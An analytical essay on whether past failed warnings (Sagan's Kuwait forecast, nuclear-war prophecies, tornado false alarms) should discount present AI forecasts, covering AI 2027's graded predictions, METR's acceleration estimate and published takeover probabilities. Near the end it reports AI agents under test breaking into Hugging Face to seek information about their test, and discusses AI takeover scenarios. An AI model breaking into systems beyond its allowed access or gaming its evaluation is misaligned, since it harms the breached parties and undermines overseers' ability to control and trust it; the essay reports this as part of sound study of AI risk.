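In January 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan made a forecast that could be tested within a year, a kind the *Bulletin* avoids. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells. On the American television program *Nightline*, Sagan said the smoke could have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which caused crop failures and hunger in Europe and North America the following year. He was especially worried about harvests in South Asia.

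His reasoning came from nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the earth. Sagan and four colleagues had published it in 1983. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But black smoke absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and makes it rise. If enough smoke gets above the weather, where rain can't remove it, it can stay there for a year or more. Sagan thought Kuwait's smoke might rise that far. The physicist Fred Singer, who appeared on the same program, expected it to stay low and wash out within days.

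Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, and the last ones burned until November. The condition of Sagan's forecast was therefore met, but South Asia did not have a year without a summer. In May and June, Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke. In 1992 they reported in *Science* that it absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sun's radiation over parts of the Persian Gulf but probably had no significant effect on the world as a whole. The fires gave off fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high, and did not stay in the air long.

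Sagan admitted the mistake in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, using it as an example of how scientists go wrong. He noted that it had been pitch black at noon around the Gulf and that temperatures there had dropped by 4 to 6 degrees Celsius. But the most important part of his forecast was wrong, and he conceded that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia was spared.

The failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires gave opponents of nuclear winter a memorable example. The novelist Michael Crichton used it in a 2003 lecture at Caltech to argue that Sagan and his colleagues had practiced politics instead of science. The fires were a weak test of the theory, though. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even if the fires had kept up that rate for eight months, they would have produced less than a million tonnes, from hundreds of separate plumes. A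 2007 study of a war between India and Pakistan assumed that burning cities would release five million tonnes within days.

Sagan applied the theory to a much smaller case, so his error counts more against his judgment than against the theory. Later evidence on the theory is mixed. In 2017 solar heating lifted smoke from Canadian forest fires from about 12 to 23 kilometers in two months, though the same mechanism had not mattered in Kuwait. But in 2018 a group at Los Alamos modeled the same India-Pakistan war and found that much less soot would reach that height.

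It is also hard to say how much Kuwait damaged the standing of nuclear winter research. The theory was already losing support by 1986, when the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder than Sagan's group had first calculated. The government had also worked against it. *Containing science* describes officials trying to take over their scientific critics' arguments, and in 1985 the Defense Department presented nuclear winter as one more reason to build missile defenses. Then the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, and most people stopped worrying about nuclear war. Researchers published little new modeling until 2007, which might have happened even if Sagan had never gone on television.

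### What false alarms do to trust

Researchers have studied false alarms more directly where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether each one was right. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the early experiments in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then canceled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on the effect of false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm records. After allowing for other differences, they found that a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. That is a serious increase, but its size implies that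 most people who would have taken shelter still did.

Surveys disagree about whether people behave this way:

- Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong.
- Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the weather service raised many false alarms trusted it less. So did people who thought it missed many tornadoes.
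- JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual rate of false alarms made no difference to whether they took shelter.
- Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents who had lived through an unnecessary hurricane evacuation order a few weeks before another storm. It had little influence on whether they left the second time.

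The size of the sacrifice a warning calls for may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a precaution means giving up 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, so a warning that is wrong three times in four is still worth obeying. If the precaution means giving up 50 units, the chance has to be above 50 percent, and the same record of false alarms is a good reason not to act. Going down to the basement takes little effort, but giving up national sovereignty, which Einstein wanted, is about as large a sacrifice as a precaution can require, so his audience had good reason to demand a much higher probability before acting.

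People seem to trust a forecast more, and use it better, when it includes a probability. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide, over many trials, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Frequent false alarms made the volunteers less likely to follow the advice and made their decisions worse, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not help much. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made the volunteers more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that forecast errors did less damage to trust when the forecast had included its uncertainty. This makes sense, because a dry road does not prove that a forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice was wrong. When the *Bulletin* asks its experts to drop their nuance, it gives up the part of a forecast that helped preserve trust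 in these experiments.

These results apply only partly to nuclear war. The volunteers in the ice experiment learned the outcome after every decision, and people in tornado country sometimes see a warning come true, which gives them a reason to keep listening. A warning of nuclear war without a date never clearly becomes a false alarm, and the public has no successful warnings of nuclear war to weigh against the failed ones. The public also hears from different people each time, so it may not hold one forecaster's mistake against the next. The research makes it plausible that failed warnings lower trust in nuclear forecasters, but it cannot show by how much.

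The closest thing to a field test was on January 13, 2018, when Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly alerted people by phone that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Researchers for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied Twitter messages from that day and found that, after the correction, common themes came to include mistrust of authority and complaints from people who had not known what to do. But an official alarm about a specific missile is much more like a tornado warning than like a physicist's opinion about the next decade.

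### Why attention fell after 1963

Failed warnings may wear out an audience, and the years after the 1963 test ban look like a good example. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and war soon dropped off the list. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded.

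Boyer gives five reasons for the decline, and failed warnings are not among them:

- The treaties and the thaw with Moscow made war seem less likely.
- Nuclear weapons became harder to picture once the tests moved underground.
- Officials promoted nuclear power so enthusiastically that the peaceful atom crowded out the destructive one.
- Strategy became a specialty that few outsiders could follow, and the theory of deterrence reassured those who tried.
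- Vietnam and the rise of the student left drew activists away.

The evidence is strongest for Vietnam as a cause of the decline. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three problems, 63 percent mentioned the war and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war. At a 1966 board meeting of SANE, the largest organization against nuclear testing, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. But the war cannot explain how the decline began, because the Student Peace Union collapsed a year before the United States sent large forces to Vietnam. The test ban fits the timing better. Rabinowitch had noticed the change of mood by January 1964 and attributed it to the treaty and the easing of tension after the Cuban crisis.

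The timing also counts against failed warnings as the main cause. Concern collapsed within about two years of the Cuban crisis, when the warnings had just come closer to being right than ever before and Snow's ten years were less than half over. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's theory of "psychic numbing" holds that people deaden their feelings about the bomb. Boyer rejects it as a full explanation because it can't account for the rises and falls in public concern, and the same objection applies to failed warnings. They pile up year after year, so they should have produced a slow decline with no recovery, but concern fell suddenly and came back around 1980. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race.

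Still, the absence of war probably contributed to some of Boyer's other causes. He quotes a journalist who wrote in 1966 that "familiarity takes the sting out of practically anything, even Armageddon". In 1968 *Business Week* observed that living with the bomb had turned out less frightening than it once seemed. These writers had got used to the bomb and were not accusing anyone of a bad forecast. Baruch had predicted in 1946 that familiarity would make existing conditions seem less and less threatening.

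The polls may also exaggerate how far concern fell, since a person can fear nuclear war and still name Vietnam as the more urgent problem. In his 1998 book *Fallout*, Boyer qualified his account of public apathy, pointing out that atomic war remained a popular subject among writers on Bible prophecy.

British polls from the next wave of concern suggest that people still believed such warnings after decades in which they had not come true. Humphrey (1981), in *Four Minutes to Midnight*, reported that nearly half of British adults expected a nuclear war in their lifetime, and fewer than one in ten thought that they and their families would survive it. In one survey 70 percent were worried about nuclear weapons, but nine out of ten of those said that nothing could be done or that they were unwilling to do anything. About 7 percent of the sample were therefore both worried and prepared to act,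 and they mentioned actions such as joining a march or writing to a newspaper.

Humphrey blamed denial, embarrassment and helplessness, among other things. He was a psychologist, but the lecture was a plea for protest and did not test these explanations. Helplessness has the best support, because many people in the survey gave it as their reason, as had many of the unworried Americans interviewed in 1946.

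## What the record means for people who warn about AI

Gordin and Ord studied the bomb partly to help people who forecast newer technologies, including AI. Gordin thinks the date of the Soviet bomb should have been easier to forecast than the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Americans had one country to watch and one technology to consider, which they had already built, and nearly all of them still got the date wrong. They did better in 1964, when they announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened, but by then satellites had photographed the test site.

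Ord treats the history of the bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", useful for hints but not as a map. Among other things, he asks whether scientists can give decision makers useful estimates of what a new technology will cost and do. The British government's secret 1941 study, the MAUD report, is a good test. Its scientists correctly judged that a uranium bomb was feasible. They expected to have the material for the first one by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early, and estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. By Ord's figures, the Americans spent about $1.2 billion on separating uranium, 60 times as much.

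The estimate was useful despite its errors. Lyman Briggs, who ran the small American program, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant then flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence argued for the bomb in Washington. Over the next three years, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as it had in the previous three. So scientists can be badly wrong about cost and somewhat wrong about dates and still give a government the one answer it needs, which in 1941 was that the bomb would work.

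### Whether old failures count against new warnings

People who doubt the dangers of AI often point to earlier predictions of disaster that didn't come true. Scott Alexander argued against this reasoning in "Coffeepocalypse," a 2024 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He had recently encountered a version which held that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and that one example proves nothing.

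Alexander then admitted that his own side also chose examples because they fitted its argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard worked out how one might happen. Alexander had found this persuasive, although it has the same form as the argument about coffee.

A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies. The atomic scientists are a much closer analogy than coffee, since they were experts warning that their own technology might destroy civilization. Alexander also considered the view that prophecies of doom have a terrible record because the world has never ended. He answered that prophecies of mass death have often come true, citing the Second World War and AIDS. That is a good answer for disasters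 that kill many people, but there can be no past example of a correct prediction that everyone would die.

He did allow that an unbiased survey of past worries would be some evidence. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that experts who call a catastrophe nearly certain are right half the time or one time in ten. The reader would then give the next such forecast a 30 percent chance of being right. One clear failure would lower that to 24 percent, and a second would lower it to 19 percent. Urey, Russell and Snow shared many assumptions, so their failed nuclear forecasts are not independent and should count for less than three separate failures.

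Old failures are therefore a reason to discount new warnings, but not to ignore them. They count mainly against people who claim near-certainty. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster is making a different kind of forecast from Urey's, and his failure is little evidence against it.

### How close the comparison is

The atomic bomb already existed in 1945, so forecasters only had to judge when another country would copy it. Nobody has yet built the AI that worries people most, and some researchers doubt that present methods can produce it.

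The event being forecast was also fairly clear. Forecasters were vague about what "having the bomb" meant, but most of the events it could refer to fell within a few years of one another, and American aircraft could detect a test explosion from its fallout. In AI, the possible events could be much further apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several things that people may be forecasting when they talk about AI "timelines", including a particular capability, the end of human involvement in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, an open takeover, and everyone's death. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people say "losing control" when they mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

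There are also more competitors in AI. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, which at least gave it something to bargain with. Today several American AI companies are close together, with Chinese ones behind them. Ord hoped in 2022 that new technologies would avoid an arms race because they weren't weapons. That hope looks weaker now that American officials talk about an AI race with China.

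Gordin points out that secrecy remains a problem but is now corporate instead of military. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a recent example. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version of METR's report, and METR conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

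The missing evidence matters because part of METR's case rested on three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

In the 1940s, people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb. In 2026, access has had the opposite effect. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, but they raised their estimates after seeing the data. The two findings are compatible because Groves was forecasting the Soviet project, and his secrets were mostly about the American one. METR had access to the project whose progress it wanted to measure, so its access should count for more than his did.

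Outsiders also have to allow for what a company gains by its claims. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet test, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted in a speech that his country already had the secret of the bomb. Gordin thinks such hints were meant to deter an American attack. An AI company may want investors to believe it is progressing quickly, but it can also have a reason to play down its progress. Anthropic had promised to take extra security measures by the time its AI made two years of progress possible in one, and in August it said it did not believe it had reached that point.

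### How people grade AI forecasts

AI forecasters are easier to check than the atomic scientists in one respect, because some of them publish measurable predictions and later grade their accuracy. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone by mid-2030.

Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, owed some of his reputation to a forecast he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake that forecast for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he was a friendly judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 forecast, when most of it was still untested, so it did not hire him because the forecast had proved right.

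In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's group estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. This is a measure of speed, not the share of predictions that came true. A pace of 65 percent means that ten months of predicted progress took a little over 15 months. The details varied a lot:

- The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
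- They expected the leading company to have annualized revenue of $18 billion. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- They expected a company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October.
- They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap turned out to be about two months at most.

The overall figure depends on how the grades are averaged. The group averaged over categories and got 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the group thought less important. The scenario's published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete contained an error, so the group graded both the published and corrected versions and found progress either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind.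 In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* side said that the very low grade for AI's help with research mostly reflected a new estimate of its starting level.

The authors graded their own predictions, but they showed their reasoning, and the result is believable. By the verdicts used for the atomic scientists, many of these predictions were partly right, because the events came late or were still on their way.

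Other people have begun to keep scorecards. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, since anyone can get a perfect score by predicting the obvious. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as unsettled. It also states in advance what evidence would change each grade, which no one did for *One World or None*.

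These forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey from the start of 2025. Forecasters expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81 percent. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a broader panel of experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

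The dates have also moved both ways. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates. After METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

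Compton also lengthened his forecasts as the Soviet test approached, though for no apparent reason, whereas the AI Futures Project publishes its reasons. Still, a forecast that can shift by three years because of one report was never very firm. If the new date is right, moving to later dates over the previous year was a mistake much like the ones American forecasters made in 1948.

Many of the new forecasts also share a source. The AI Futures Project called METR's report the biggest single influence on its update, and Zvi describes other people changing their dates in response to it. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, the forecasts that rely on its report will probably all be wrong, so their agreement shouldn't be very reassuring.

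There are two good objections to the new dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. He cites internal OpenAI and Google data suggesting that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in messy real work, and that the gap between OpenAI's data and the forecasts widened from June to October. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only the acceleration of AI research. An AI excellent at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect.

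Tadepalli's objection resembles the one Groves made about industry. Groves was right about the bottleneck but underestimated what an all-out effort could do. AI companies are also spending enormous sums, which might shorten the delays Tadepalli expects, though money can't speed up every kind of experiment.

### Catastrophe is harder to grade

Nearly all of these grades concern what AI can do, how much computing power it uses or how much money it earns. Forecasts of catastrophe have hardly been tested, because most have no date or a date that has not arrived. *AI 2027* did include one forecast about dangerous behavior, and it was optimistic. It predicted that by late 2025 AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. When the forecasters graded this prediction, they named a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

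The atomic scientists were mostly right about weapons but mostly wrong about how soon the weapons would lead to war. A forecaster's good record on AI benchmarks is therefore some reason to trust their next benchmark prediction, but a much weaker reason to trust their prediction of a takeover. Whether a takeover happens also depends on what the AI tries to do, how companies and governments respond, and whether anyone can stop it.

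AI has had at least one serious incident that resembles a near miss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for information about the test. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, discussed the break-in in three public lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* summarizes Christiano (2026) as saying that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are large exceptions. Like the Cold War's false alarms, the incident shows that a dangerous kind of failure can happen, but not how often it would end in disaster.

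### The warnings of November 2026

Public warnings about AI became much more specific in the autumn of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, was due to brief American senators privately on September 16, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. He was scheduled to address European Union leaders in November. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that Christiano's talk of 18 months was "terrifying".

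Christiano gave several figures that month. Patel (2026) reports a one-in-three chance in *Paul Christiano*, and Constantin (2026) reports about 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The table lists these with other warnings from the same month.

| Warning | Event | Date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI smarter than people | Within 10 years | None | "Might" |
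| Lifland | Humanity no longer in control of its future | Within 3 to 12 months | None | "Very worried" that it "might" |
| Christiano, reported by Patel | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | Within a year | No slowing down | 1 in 3 |
| Christiano, reported by Constantin | An AI takeover | Next year | None reported | About 10% |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | No substantial slowdown, by implication | 35 to 65% |

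The last three are much better forecasts in form than most of what the atomic scientists said in public. Urey called war "inevitable" but gave no date, and Snow was so certain that he left no room for luck. Hinton's and Lifland's warnings have dates, but they say only what "might" happen, so no outcome can prove them wrong. Freedom Bunker reports that Hinton has also put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but its account gives no date. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a 10 percent figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". *Time* had made much the same complaint about Einstein's estimate of the dead in 1947.

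Christiano's two figures are easy to confuse. He gives a 33 percent chance that AI will be *able* to overthrow a government and a 10 percent chance that it will take over. If both cover the same period and conditions, he puts the chance that an AI with the ability would take over at about 30 percent (0.10 / 0.33). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gives an example of a takeover in which AI overpowers governments and makes the decisions humans used to make. The takeover forecast would be easier to score than the one about ability, because nobody may be able to tell whether an AI could overthrow a government unless it tries.

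Christiano's one-in-three forecast would also lose little credibility if the event didn't happen. Compared with a skeptic's forecast of 1 percent, a year without the event would favor the skeptic by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.99 / 0.67), while the event happening would favor Christiano by 33 to 1. This is legitimate, because he never said the event was likely, but many people won't do the arithmetic. Patel's full headline was "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", and if that hasn't happened by November 2027, a reader who remembers only the headline will probably think the forecast failed.

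Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts both assume no deliberate slowdown, a condition that could cause the same argument as Snow's test ban. If one company pauses for a month, or governments sign a weak agreement, supporters could call the forecasts void and critics could call that an excuse. The forecasters could prevent some of this by stating now how large a slowdown would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly credits Anthropic with naming a date but asks for a prediction precise enough to prove false.

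### Overstating the danger or keeping quiet

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could learn opposite lessons from the atomic scientists. One is that exaggerated warnings make people less likely to trust later ones. In the nuclear case, Mueller uses a list of failed prophecies to dismiss present fears, and critics of the nuclear winter theory used Sagan's mistake about Kuwait against it. Research on false alarms also suggests this, although most of it is about weather warnings.

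*AI 2027* has already had a mild version of this problem. Its authors had called the scenario one possibility among several, and its timeline was faster than most of them expected. When they published later dates, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, said in its headline that the expert had changed his mind. It also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction. The authors' careful wording did not prevent this coverage, just as Szilard's did not stop newspapers from reporting his many hydrogen bombs as one.

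The opposite lesson is that caution can do more harm than exaggeration. The Franck Report was more careful than anything the scientists later told the public, and officials ignored it. Groves and Compton gave the most reassuring dates for the Soviet bomb, and anyone who planned around them would have had much less time than he thought. Neither Groves nor the head of the CIA, whose agency's dates were also too late, suffered much for the mistake, which suggests that forecasters have less to fear from false reassurance than from a false alarm. In AI, too, respectable experts have recently tended to expect too little progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, acknowledges one such error. The earlier expectation was that AI could manage easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but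 the factor turned out to be about 20.

The nuclear record supports speaking early about what a technology will be able to do, since the experts predicted that well and the forecasts that did harm were the reassuring ones. It also supports being much more modest about when catastrophe will follow. The evidence that exaggeration damaged the atomic scientists' standing is weak, because politics affected it so much more. But there is also little sign that claiming near-certainty gained them anything they wouldn't have gained by giving a probability high enough to frighten people.

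People who warn about AI also risk being believed about the danger but not about the remedy, as happened to the atomic scientists in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence. An official could easily agree with him about China and the need for better security, but still tell the companies to speed up.
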